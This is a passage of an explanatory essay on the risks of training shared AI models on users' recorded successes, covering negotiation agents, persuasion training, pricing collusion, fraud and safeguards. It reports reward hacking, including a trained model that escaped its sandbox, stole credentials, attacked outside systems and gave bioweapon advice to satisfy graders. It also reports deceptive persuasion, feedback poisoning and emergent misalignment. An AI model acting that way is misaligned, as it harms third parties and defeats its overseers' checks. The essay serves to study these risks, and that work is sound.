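Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) suggests that people who lose out in a negotiation may not notice, so the developer may not receive complaints that would give it a reason to correct the model. In December 2025, AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees, who each had $100 to spend. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and the agents then negotiated without further human involvement.

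The company ran four parallel versions of the market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants exchanged goods according to the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The median price was $12. One seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when an Opus agent sold it and $38 when a Haiku agent did. These estimates come only from completed deals, so Opus may have done better partly by finding better opportunities.

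Participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for those made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic did not train the agents on the outcomes, so the experiment cannot show what such training would teach them. It shows that a gap in bargaining ability can cost people money without affecting their ratings. If training widened the gap, satisfaction scores might not reveal it. But the participants were colleagues trading mostly cheap items, and someone who overpaid for a house might examine the deal more carefully. After accounting for sellers' asking prices, Anthropic also found that telling agents to negotiate aggressively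 made no detectable difference to prices, so people with a weaker agent may not be able to make up for its weakness with instructions.

### When better bargaining creates value

A skilled negotiator can also increase the surplus instead of just taking more of it. If Saturday delivery is worth $15 to the fridge buyer and costs the seller $5, an agent that suggests it raises the surplus from $40 to $50. Lewis and colleagues measured this with *Pareto optimality*, meaning that neither side could do better without the other doing worse. Of the deals people made with the imitator, 66 per cent were Pareto optimal, compared with 82 per cent for the agent that combined reinforcement learning and planning. But many of that agent's negotiations ended without a deal.

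A negotiator can win a larger share of the surplus without closing fewer deals. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had five leading models play both buyer and seller against one another in 15,000 negotiations. The most successful model had both the largest share of the surplus and the highest deal rate. It opened far from its limit and then conceded enough to close. The most accommodating buyer did worst on both measures. Training also raised the deal rate of Liu's buyer from 73 to 92 per cent against the kind of seller it had practised on.

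What an agent learns depends heavily on the details of the reward. Bergemann and colleagues also trained Qwen models, first on examples of negotiations and then by reinforcement learning. The examples roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but reduced their deal rate. Reinforcement learning restored the deal rate, but the models lost some of their gain in share. The researchers attribute this to a reward that could not distinguish a sensible refusal from a bad acceptance, so the models learned to close deals. A user represented by such an agent could lose money while the developer recorded more successes.

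Weaker parties could benefit most from trained agents. A tenant who bargains once a year faces a landlord who does it every week, and an agent trained on thousands of negotiations could make up for the tenant's lack of practice. Liu's trained buyer was far smaller than several of the models it outperformed, so good representation may not require the most expensive model. Against a seller told to refuse nearly every offer, the trained buyer got 13 per cent of the surplus in the deals it made, while GPT-5.4 got less than 2 per cent.

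But the landlord can use an agent too. Project Deal suggests that the advantage would go to whichever side has the better agent, and the self-play experiment suggests that even a shared model may serve one role better than the other. A rise in one side's average gain could come from better deals, from higher or lower prices, or from deceiving the other side, so a developer would need to measure the total surplus and its division separately to find out whether training had helped.

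### Competing for customers, votes and attention

In a sales pitch, the other side may never bargain. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, or social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o mini simulated an audience of twenty people, who each compared two versions and chose one.

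One training method, *rejection fine-tuning*, trains the model to reproduce the version that most of the audience preferred. The other, *text feedback*, also trains it to predict what each audience member thought of the two versions. Another model, GPT-4o, then checked messages about new products, candidates and articles for false or harmful content. The prompts for these messages had included an instruction to stay truthful.

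The table shows the results with text feedback. The second column shows how far the trained model's win rate against its original version exceeded 50 per cent. The third shows the share of messages containing misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | False or misleading messages |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | +0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
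| Sales, Llama | +5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | +3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | +4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | +7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | +2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

In one sales pitch, the trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention. In a social media post, a trained model gave a death toll of 80, when the reported toll was at least 78. The same training increased populist rhetoric in the campaign statements, from 27 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 23 to 25 per cent for Llama.

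The paper's headline percentages make the changes in sales sound larger than they were. The 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing was from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. With 1,024 test products, that is about 23 misleading pitches before training and 27 after, which could easily be chance. Qwen's pitches became slightly more misleading although they barely won more often, so the fine-tuning itself may have caused some of the change. The near-tripling of Qwen's social media disinformation is much harder to dismiss. On the same task, Llama's disinformation fell while its win rate rose, so success with an audience does not always require more falsehood.

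The gains carried over to people in one test, where participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 per cent). This shows that the descriptions were more persuasive, but it doesn't show that the false claims made them so.

The election results also depend on the opponent being an untrained model. If both candidates used the trained version, each would again win half the time and the pooled objective would be no higher than before training, but voters would still see the extra disinformation. This resembles the bargain in which both agents learn to press hard, except that the harm falls on voters, who are not in the pool.

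### How pricing programs can learn not to compete

Sellers can also gain at buyers' expense by not competing with one another. Suppose two shops earn $10,000 a week each if both charge a high price and $6,000 each if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $16,000 for a week. If its rival then charges the low price for two weeks and the first shop has to match it, the first shop earns $28,000 over the three weeks, compared with $30,000 if it had kept its price high. Undercutting is therefore unprofitable when each shop expects the other to retaliate in this way.

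Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found that simple programs can learn to collude by trial and error. The programs set prices in a simulated market using Q-learning, which Krueger and colleagues also tested. They could see past prices but could not communicate, and nobody had told them to cooperate. They still settled on prices above the competitive level. When the researchers forced one to cut its price, the other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs needed very long training in a stable market, and real markets rarely stay stable for that long.

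Competitors that use the same software may not need to learn to retaliate. For example, two landlords might each rent out 90 flats at $1,500 a month. If landlord A lowers the rent to $1,450, eight more tenants move in, six of them from landlord B's building.

| | Landlord A's revenue | Landlord B's revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1,500 | $135,000 | $135,000 | $270,000 |
| A charges $1,450 | $142,100 | $126,000 | $268,100 |

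Acting alone, Landlord A would cut its rent. A model trained on the total revenue of both landlords would advise against the cut, because most of A's new tenants would come from B. Training on the combined gains of a buyer and a seller removed the incentive to push the price up, but the landlords' total leaves out the tenants' savings, so the model has an incentive to keep rents high.

Release decisions can create the same incentive if the developer tests versions of the software in different cities and keeps the one with the highest average revenue.

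### The RealPage cases

RealPage sells software that recommends daily rents for available apartments. According to Newsday, landlords do not have to follow the recommendations, but critics say the software's access to confidential data helps clients charge the highest possible rent. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage used private information from competing landlords, and that some features limited rent decreases or aligned competitors' prices. These allegations are evidence about the risks of pooling competitors' information. They are not evidence that a model learned to collude from being rewarded for higher rents, because they concern shared data and features that people designed.

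The private lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators have largely ended. A federal court in Tennessee approved the settlements, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settlement fund is $359,925,000, for people who rented in buildings covered by the software between October 2018 and November 2025 (official settlement website: Angeion Group, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*). The companies that settled deny wrongdoing, and the court did not decide who was right, so the settlements do not establish how much the software raised rents, if at all.

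Government cases have continued separately. In November 2025, the Justice Department proposed a settlement with RealPage that included no damages or admission of wrongdoing. The department was still defending the agreement before a federal court in North Carolina in May 2026 (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*). A group of states has told that court that the federal deal does not end their claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the Tennessee litigation, a judge ruled that the attorneys general of four states and Washington, D.C. can seek fines and injunctions, but that the private settlements bar them from bringing claims on behalf of their residents (Law360, *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*).

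The proposed federal settlement with RealPage sets separate rules for recommending rents and for training models. RealPage would have to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and any private data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It also could not model geographic effects for areas smaller than a state, and a court-appointed monitor would check that it complied. Cursor's training needs fresh data, but the settlement requires old data for rents because year-old leases from across a state reveal little about what the building next door will charge this month.

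## How harmful users' successes can shape the shared model

Some users have unlawful goals, such as fraud. A training system that records only whether users succeed rewards the model for helping them just as it does for helping anyone else. This can make the model more likely to help with fraud, and better at it. Other users may rate answers dishonestly to change what the model tells everyone else, and training on harmful tasks can also make a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Experiments have demonstrated these last two effects. The claim that fraudsters who rate honestly would make a model refuse less often rests mostly on argument, with some support from simulations and real conversations.

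### How a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a fraudster asks an assistant for a message that will frighten a pensioner into sending money. The recorded success is 1 if the assistant writes the message and the money arrives, but 0 if the assistant refuses, because the fraudster has not reached the goal.

Reinforcement learning usually compares each result with a *baseline*, the score that training expects on average. The difference is the *advantage*:

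A = R − b

where R is the reward and b the baseline. If 70 per cent of all tasks in the pool succeed, b is 0.7. The refusal then has an advantage of −0.7 and the successful fraud an advantage of +0.3, so training makes refusing less likely and helping more likely.

The speed of the change depends on how often the model already helps. If it helps with probability p, and its help always succeeds, the average push towards helping is

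p(1 − p)(0.3 + 0.7) = p(1 − p)

measured on the log-odds of helping. A model that helps one time in a thousand gets a push of about 0.001, while one that helps one time in ten gets a push of 0.09, which is 90 times as strong. Firm refusals therefore resist at first, but every lapse makes the next one likelier, and the erosion speeds up. The baseline cancels out of the average, so choosing a different one would not reverse the direction.

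The same pressure is useful when a novelist wants threatening dialogue for a villain. The novelist also counts a refusal as a failure, and training would rightly make the model less cautious with that request. But the success score does not distinguish the novelist from the fraudster. Honest users' records also do little to protect the pensioner, because they mostly concern other requests. For a similar reason, satisfied users did not stop the simulated therapy chatbot from exploiting a small minority.

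### What real users reward

Some people reward a model for not refusing. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations: WildChat, which people used for everyday tasks, and LMSYS, where many came to compare and test models. From each collection, the researchers sampled 1,000 requests that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints and 1,000 at random, and scored them for toxic language with an automatic tool.

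In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise a model for answering improper ones. In LMSYS, many of the praised answers followed jailbreak attempts, and users praised the model to encourage it to carry out harmful tasks.

This is direct evidence that unfiltered praise can favour harmful answers, but the effect may be small. Toxic language is only a rough sign of a harmful purpose, and the classifier that identified praise and complaints matched human labels only about 55 per cent of the time in full conversations. Refusals made up about 2.5 per cent of answers in LMSYS and under 1 per cent in WildChat, and were not noticeably more common among answers that drew complaints. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were also the best written on average. Much of the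 pressure against refusals may therefore come from people testing a model's limits.

Meta's reward model for hearts penalised some justified refusals. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the adversarial examples that caused this with a lightweight safety classifier, but it helped only marginally. They then left the examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract them. In general, they found that as hearts rose, helpfulness rose and safety fell.

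In simulation, users' ratings can override safety training. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, the behaviour that simulated users rewarded most was often the opposite of what safety training had taught the model. The model still learned that behaviour, even though it could discover it only by producing it at random.

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* found no such obvious damage from training on real WildChat conversations, but its main tests would not have shown whether the model refused less often.

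### Why disguised requests get through

A filter can remove openly criminal requests from the training data, but it can check only the text. A fraudster who wants a firm payment reminder for a fake invoice may write exactly what a plumber with a late-paying customer would write, and nothing in the conversation would show that the invoice is fake.

Suppose a million requests include 5,000 from fraudsters, 3,000 of them open and 2,000 disguised. A filter that catches 95 per cent of the open requests and 10 per cent of the disguised ones leaves 150 open and 1,800 disguised, so disguised requests make up 92 per cent of the remaining fraud. They are also the ones the model probably helped with, so they supply most of the fraudsters' recorded successes. A stricter filter would also have to discard many legitimate requests, such as plumbers' reminders.

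Filtering is even harder when data arrive continuously. A developer that trains a model on a customer's dataset can inspect the whole dataset first. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* (2026), an essay on models that keep learning after release, argues that a malicious user of such a model could supply harmful examples one at a time, which would be much harder to detect. The essay also warns that a model could learn dangerous information during use, even if developers had kept it out of the initial training text.

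Disguised requests can teach the model a harmful skill without weakening its refusals, because the requests don't reveal a crime to refuse. If frightened people pay faster, training favours frightening words, and because users share the same weights, the model may then use those words for the next person who asks for a payment reminder. That person may be another fraudster, or a plumber whose customer then receives a needlessly threatening letter.

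This seems right for any skill that fraud and honest work share, but fraudsters add little to the training of those skills. Honest debt collectors also want their letters to work, and they far outnumber the fraudulent ones. El and Zou's sales experiment made a model more persuasive without any fraudsters in the audience. Fraudsters' records would matter more for skills that honest users rarely need, such as keeping a victim from consulting relatives, but a request for help with that is harder to disguise. None of these studies measured how much a shared model learns from disguised fraud.

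### Votes meant to mislead

*Feedback poisoning* means giving deliberately misleading feedback to change how the model treats other people. For example, a poisoner might praise a false answer that is of no use to them so that other people will receive it. A fraudster who truthfully reports a success is not poisoning the feedback, because the report isn't misleading.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasons to expect such an attack to fail: thousands of honest users should outweigh one liar, and a user can only rate the model's answers, not write them. The study simulated an attacker who could only send prompts and vote. The attacker got the model to produce a false statement some of the time and voted for it whenever it appeared. The study mixed these votes with ordinary feedback from a public dataset, trained the model on the result, and then asked it questions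 without the attacker's prompts, as any other user would.

In the main experiments, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples. On multiple-choice questions about an invented animal, the share of false answers rose from 5 per cent to 51 or 65 per cent, depending on how the attacker worded the prompts. On questions about financial news, it rose from 34 to 81 per cent. The attacker also promoted code that does not check whether it has connected to the genuine server. The trained model then wrote such code in 60 per cent of its solutions to open-ended programming tasks.

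False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. The model still gave its original answers after training on up to 5,000 examples, with as many as 40 per cent of them poisoned. When the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, 16 per cent of the answers were false. Hillel and colleagues suggest that insecure code was easier to promote because the model could already write it, so the votes only had to make it do so more often.

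The number of poisoned votes mattered more than their share. When the researchers mixed 100 poisoned votes on financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false answer 73 per cent of the time. They explain that the attacker's votes all shift the model in one direction on one subject, while ordinary votes concern other subjects and do not counteract them. If so, popular subjects should be safer than obscure ones, since honest users would rate the same answers.

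The experiments used small open models with 7 billion parameters, so they don't show how a commercial product with its own safeguards would respond. A pool of a million ratings would dilute 100 votes a hundred times more than the test with 10,000 did. The effect also depended on the training method. Most of the experiments used KTO, the method from the therapy simulations. With an alternative that learns from pairs of answers, the paper reports figures of only 11 per cent for multiple choice and 5 per cent for open answers. But scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after the poisoning, so a developer checking only overall ability would have seen nothing wrong.

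Recording which edits users keep, instead of how they vote, would deter a programmer who has to work with the code, but an attacker who has no use for the code would lose nothing by keeping the edits.

The best-known case of users corrupting a chatbot is Tay, which Microsoft released in March 2016 to talk with people on Twitter and adapt to what they wrote. Within a day, users had got it to post racist and abusive messages, and Microsoft withdrew it, blaming a coordinated attack. Some of the worst messages were phrases that users had told Tay to repeat.

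Tay could repeat a phrase without any change to its weights, and it was not learning from a record of whether its users had reached their goals. Its users also supplied many of the offensive words, whereas a model trained on success writes the words itself and users provide only the score. Tay's offensive posts were public within hours, but insecure code could sit in people's programs for months before anyone noticed.

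### From insecure code to general misconduct

Harmful training data can change a model's behaviour on subjects that the data never mention. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 experiment in which Betley and others discovered the effect. They trained GPT-4o on programming requests that the assistant always answered with insecure code, which the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming.

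Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and found the same effect with 6,000 examples of bad advice on each of several subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice misaligned the model slightly more than obviously wrong advice. This is worrying for training on users' successes, because users would probably reject obvious errors but reward some subtle ones.

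Reinforcement learning had the same effect. The OpenAI team rewarded o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for giving wrong answers in four subjects. This is closer to learning from success signals, since the model received only scores, not bad answers to copy. It became misaligned in many of the tests, and the effect was stronger if it had started without safety training. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described itself as a different character, such as a "bad boy" persona.

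That fits the team's explanation. A language model first learns from text that contains many kinds of characters, and it learns to imitate all of them. Training it on bad advice makes it more likely to imitate the kind of character who gives bad advice, including that character's other traits. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest when the model processed text by morally dubious characters. Amplifying the pattern made the original model give misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models stopped most of their misconduct.

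### How much bad data it takes

The OpenAI team also trained GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad examples. Mild misalignment appeared when 25 per cent of the health advice was wrong, but in the coding data it appeared only when 75 per cent of the code was insecure. The internal pattern was already more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad, although the models still passed every behavioural test. The damage was easy to undo, since training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent.

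But a model can pass such tests and still misbehave in particular situations. Dubiński and colleagues trained two models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked each model the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Model and share of insecure code | Plain questions | Answers formatted like code |
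|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1, 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1, 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Some misalignment remained in the code format even when only 5 per cent of the training data was insecure code. Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations still gave misaligned answers to questions with coding cues. OpenAI's repair may therefore have removed only the misalignment that its tests could detect.

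The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20 per cent of the training examples were recipes with a poisonous ingredient, all of them for fish dishes. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to plain questions, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when users said they were bored on a fishing trip.

In a pool of real users, harmful successes would also cluster in certain kinds of work, such as cold calling. If these results hold for them too, a model might misbehave on requests that resemble that work and seem fine on all others.

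Emergent misalignment also depends on how the training data present a harmful answer. The 2025 study found none when the requests explained that the insecure code was for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues later found some in GPT-4.1, but only when the test questions resembled the training requests. This suggests that disguised fraud would cause less misalignment than open fraud, because the conversation gives the model's help an innocent purpose. Open fraud is also the easiest to filter out. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, so a developer cannot predict the damage from the share of bad data alone.

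### When the bad examples come from cheating

Even without a criminal user, a model can produce its own bad examples by reward hacking. When OpenAI's researchers trained models to cheat on real programming problems, the models became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly misaligned. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 study of reward hacking found that a model still misbehaved in certain contexts after further training on human feedback.

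In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (August 2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model of the same class as Claude Opus, which they called Hacker-Opus, on 80 of the company's production training environments, all of which they knew a model could cheat in. In simulated security tests, Hacker-Opus broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to steal an answer key. In one simulation, it read an earlier agent's notes about deciding against an attack for ethical reasons, then carried out an attack itself. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack. To satisfy a grader, Hacker-Opus also gave advice on building biological weapons.

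Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or no rewarded way to misbehave. The researchers found no sign that it sought rewards beyond the current task or tried to preserve itself. They consider the experiment a plausible stand-in for a training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent cheating.

The rewards came from training environments, so the experiment provides no direct evidence about users. But in online training, the user's reaction serves as the grade. If a model pursued that reaction as Hacker-Opus pursued its graders' scores, the condition under which it misbehaved would be present in almost every conversation.

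Qi and colleagues tentatively suggest that reward hacking contributed to real incidents in 2026 in which AI models attacked outside systems during security tests. Anthropic examined the incidents involving its own models and could not identify a single root cause. It acknowledged that its pre-release audits had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### Whether a job can change a model's values

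Legitimate work might also change a model for the worse. Before release, a developer chooses the training tasks and can remove those that reward bad behaviour. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that after release, the tasks are whatever jobs customers assign, and that the model becomes more like an agent that does well at them. The essay compares this to how work changes people. Those who bill by the hour can become less honest about their time, and those who sell or negotiate often get better at manipulating others. Researchers understand little about how language models generalise, so nobody can be sure that habits a model learns in one job won't carry over to others.

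Experiments support part of this. The models that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained for profit became less honest in their negotiations. Liang and colleagues' shopping chatbot became worse at recognising invented answers after training on immediate ratings, which is some evidence of effects outside the job. But that is far from a change in values, and the comparison with salespeople is only an analogy. Many people who exaggerate at work are honest at home. The experiments with fish recipes suggest that a model could similarly confine a bad habit to one kind of work, which would limit the harm but make it harder to find.

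The essay describes two other ways a model's goals might shift. A model could notice that two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and resolve the conflict by ranking one above the other. In the past, such a conclusion disappeared when the conversation ended, but a model that keeps learning could retain it. If many copies share their weights or a store of memories, one copy's conclusion could also spread to the rest. These are arguments about what future systems might do. They are more worrying if updates can move a model arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested, but the essay describes the public release of such models as somewhat unlikely. It also notes that a developer could use the same fast learning to correct a model soon after it misbehaves.

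### Reasons to expect less damage

Harmful requests are probably a small part of most pools. If fraudsters supplied 0.5 per cent of the records, their share would be a tenth of the share of insecure code (5 per cent) that still left some misalignment in Dubiński's experiment, and a fiftieth of the share of bad health advice (25 per cent) that caused visible misalignment at OpenAI. Filters would reduce it further, and *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* cites Xiao and Aranguri's finding that filtering production data reduces misalignment. Most of the remaining records would show the model doing honest work.

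These arguments are most convincing as reasons not to expect a broad change in the model's conduct, because many kinds of good examples can counteract a few bad ones. They are less convincing for refusals and poisoned votes, since honest users supply few examples on the same narrow subject. They also depend on a large and varied pool. But a company can now train a model on its own results, and in a firm that sells worthless investments by telephone, nearly every recorded success would be harmful.

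None of these studies reports a deployed language model that turned harmful because people with harmful goals had succeeded. The closest public case is the GPT-4o update of April 2025, in which users' ratings probably increased the model's flattery, but those ratings came from ordinary people who liked the answers. A developer could easily overlook a gradual loss of refusals, because recorded success would rise and complaints about needless refusals would fall, as they would if the model were improving.

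## Safeguards and how well they work

A developer can intervene when choosing which records to keep, how to score and combine them, which weights to update, and when to release the result. Most safeguards also prevent some of the learning that made online training attractive.

### Choosing which records to learn from

Before scoring anything, the developer can exclude conversations with harmful goals. Contested goals need a finer rule. In a dispute over a rental deposit, for example, the developer could ignore who got the money and score only the parts of the work that both sides would want done properly, such as quoting the lease correctly. The model would then learn to write accurate letters for both tenants and landlords, but less about which letters win disputes.

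A filter for harmful goals has to remove the model's refusals as well as the conversations in which it helped, or training will still push the model towards helping. Suppose the filter deletes the conversations in which the model helped a fraudster but keeps the refusals because they are harmless text. In the earlier example, helping had an advantage of +0.3 and refusing had −0.7, so this filter would only reduce the push towards helping from p(1 − p) to 0.7p(1 − p).

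Strict filters can discard most of the data. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes using GPT-4o-mini to filter 92,840 pairs of answers from two public datasets and keep only those with a safe preferred answer and an unsafe rejected one. Only 11.8 per cent were kept. In one dataset, 82 per cent of the preferred answers were unsafe, because annotators had marked the safer of two answers and both could be harmful. In the other, 87 per cent of the rejected answers were safe and had usually been rejected for being less helpful. Many of the discarded pairs were therefore harmless, but they could not teach a model to tell safe answers from unsafe ones.

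Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested what happens when a filter runs every night for weeks. A small Qwen model did 30 tasks a day, mostly on a simulated shopping site. A simulated user reacted to each attempt, a judge chose which attempts to keep, and the model trained on those overnight. Kongsilp ran 127 such "lives", lasting from two weeks to a year.

One judge was a separate model that assessed success from the user's reactions. Its second version counted polite resignation as success, and three of its five lives collapsed after the first night's training. The third version first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict at all. Four of its five lives stayed close to the results of training on true outcomes for two weeks, but by day 60 they had declined to the level of a model that judged its own work. The accepted examples were still clean, but there were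 too few of them, and Kongsilp suggests that a lopsided selection may also have narrowed the model's skills.

Across 97 two-week lives, a higher share of failures among the training examples strongly predicted a worse result at the end of the life (rank correlation −0.81). The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and larger ones might tolerate more errors. In a second test, on customer service, customers could not see whether the agent had done what they asked. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 per cent of the examples it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent, so reading reactions more accurately would not have solved the problem.

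*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that even benign training data can weaken a model's safety behaviour, because the resulting changes to the weights can be destructive. A filter that reads only the text cannot detect such changes.

### Penalising deception and harm to others

The developer can subtract penalties from the success score:

R = s − λ_D D − λ_H H

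Here, s is the recorded success, D measures how much the model deceived anyone, H measures the harm to third parties, and the two λ factors set the weight of each penalty.

In the fridge sale, dumping the old fridge outside a neighbour's house raised the recorded gains from $40 to $55 but cost the neighbour $30. If the penalty weight λ_H is 1, dumping scores 25 and legal disposal scores 40. If λ_H is 0.4, dumping scores 43, which is higher than legal disposal. Detection matters as much as the size of the penalty. If λ_H is 1 but the developer learns about only one dumped fridge in three, the average penalty is 10 and dumping scores 45, again higher than legal disposal.

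The main difficulty is finding someone to measure the harm that users cause to other people. Users have a reason to hide it, and a neighbour harmed by a sale may not know that an AI arranged it. A second model can check a conversation for threats but cannot tell whether an invoice is genuine. A complaints channel would let outsiders report harm, but a landlord who rightly lost a dispute could also use it to complain.

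Auditors could investigate a random sample of cases and use the results to correct a cheaper automatic judge. If they found three times as much harm as the judge had flagged, the developer could triple the penalty. This would work if the judge missed cases at random, but if it always missed one kind of harm, training would favour that kind.

Deception is easier to measure when the developer has a record of the facts, such as a log showing that a booking failed. Even then, the judge in the therapy and booking experiments missed subtler forms.

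Errors in the reward can also weaken refusals. *CleanRM* (2026) uses a small amount of clean feedback to correct a scoring model trained on noisy feedback. In its case study, chatbots trained with an uncorrected scoring model, or with one of four other correction methods, obeyed jailbreak prompts. One wrote messages persuading a teenager to try drugs. Chatbots trained with the new method refused. These examples show that the choice of scoring model can determine whether a chatbot refuses, but because they were selected, they don't show how often this happens.

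Penalties may also be least effective when tasks change. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares learning methods on a sequence of tasks. Adding a safety cost to one method consistently reduced its violations. But with every method, violations rose at the start of each new task, even though the safety rules stayed the same. If assistants behave similarly, the risk would be highest when users start bringing them a new kind of work.

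### Capping influence and using robust averages

Limiting how much each person contributes to an update protects the pool from heavy users and attackers. In the earlier example, terse answers (style A) had the higher average over requests because the seventy people who preferred them sent ten requests each, while the thirty who needed explanations (style B) sent one each. If the developer counts at most two requests per person, B wins 55 to 51. But the cap leaves only 170 of the 730 records, which roughly doubles the random error.

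The developer can also cap the change to the weights that each user's data requests. If g_u is that change, the cap replaces it with

g_u × min(1, C / ‖g_u‖)

where ‖g_u‖ is its size and C the largest size allowed. In an equal average over n users, nobody can then move the weights by more than C/n. Someone with 100 accounts can still move them by up to 100C/n, so the protection depends on how hard it is to create fake accounts. A cap on each account's total influence also does not stop an attacker from spending all of it on one obscure subject, where few honest users vote.

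A *robust average* is one that a few extreme values cannot move far. Suppose five users score an answer 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 1.0. The mean is 0.4, which is higher than four of the five scores. The median, or middle score, is 0.3. If the fifth user had given 0.3 instead of 1.0, the mean would have fallen to 0.26, but the median would still have been 0.3.

The median treats the user who gave 1.0 the same way whether that user is an attacker promoting a false answer or the one college applicant who learned how to afford a degree. Using the median also favours style A in the example above, because the median person succeeds 60 per cent of the time with A and 50 per cent with B. That result would hold even if the thirty failed every time. If the records contain only successes and failures, the median is whatever happened to the majority.

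A developer could investigate extreme scores before discounting them. Scores from old accounts with varied histories are more likely to reflect a real need. But attackers can imitate such histories, and people with unusual needs may be new users.

### Rewarding what opposed groups both endorse

*Bridging* means favouring content that people who usually disagree both rate highly. The best-known example is Community Notes on X, where volunteers write notes correcting misleading posts and other volunteers rate them. X published the algorithm, which predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

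r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n

Here μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u f_n is how well the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the approval that viewpoint does not explain, and X shows a note to everyone if i_n is high enough. The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from who agrees with whom, without anyone labeling them as left or right.

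Bridging prevents a large camp from getting its preferred note selected through numbers alone. Suppose 80 per cent of raters belong to one camp, which approves of note A 90 per cent of the time, while the other camp approves of it 10 per cent of the time. Both camps approve of note B 70 per cent of the time. A's average approval is 74 per cent, higher than B's 70. Bridging removes the effect of viewpoint, which leaves A at about 50 per cent and B at 70, so it selects B.

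Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* that a note cut further reposts by almost half. It cut reposts over a post's whole life by only about 12 per cent, because most of the spreading had happened before the note appeared. The camps may also never agree on a note. In *Rated Not Helpful*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024), a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading election posts for which volunteers had written accurate notes. It reported that X had not shown the notes to all users for 74 per cent of the posts.

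In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025) propose using the volunteers' ratings to train models that write notes. This would turn bridging into a training reward. They warn that such a model could learn to write polished notes that convince people on both sides but are wrong.

Bridging suits questions of opinion, where a pooled rating would otherwise reward a model for flattering the majority. It is less useful when people don't disagree along recognisable group lines, or when the people harmed don't give ratings. For example, the buyer and seller of a new fridge might both approve of leaving the old one outside a neighbour's house.

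### Keeping lessons out of the shared weights

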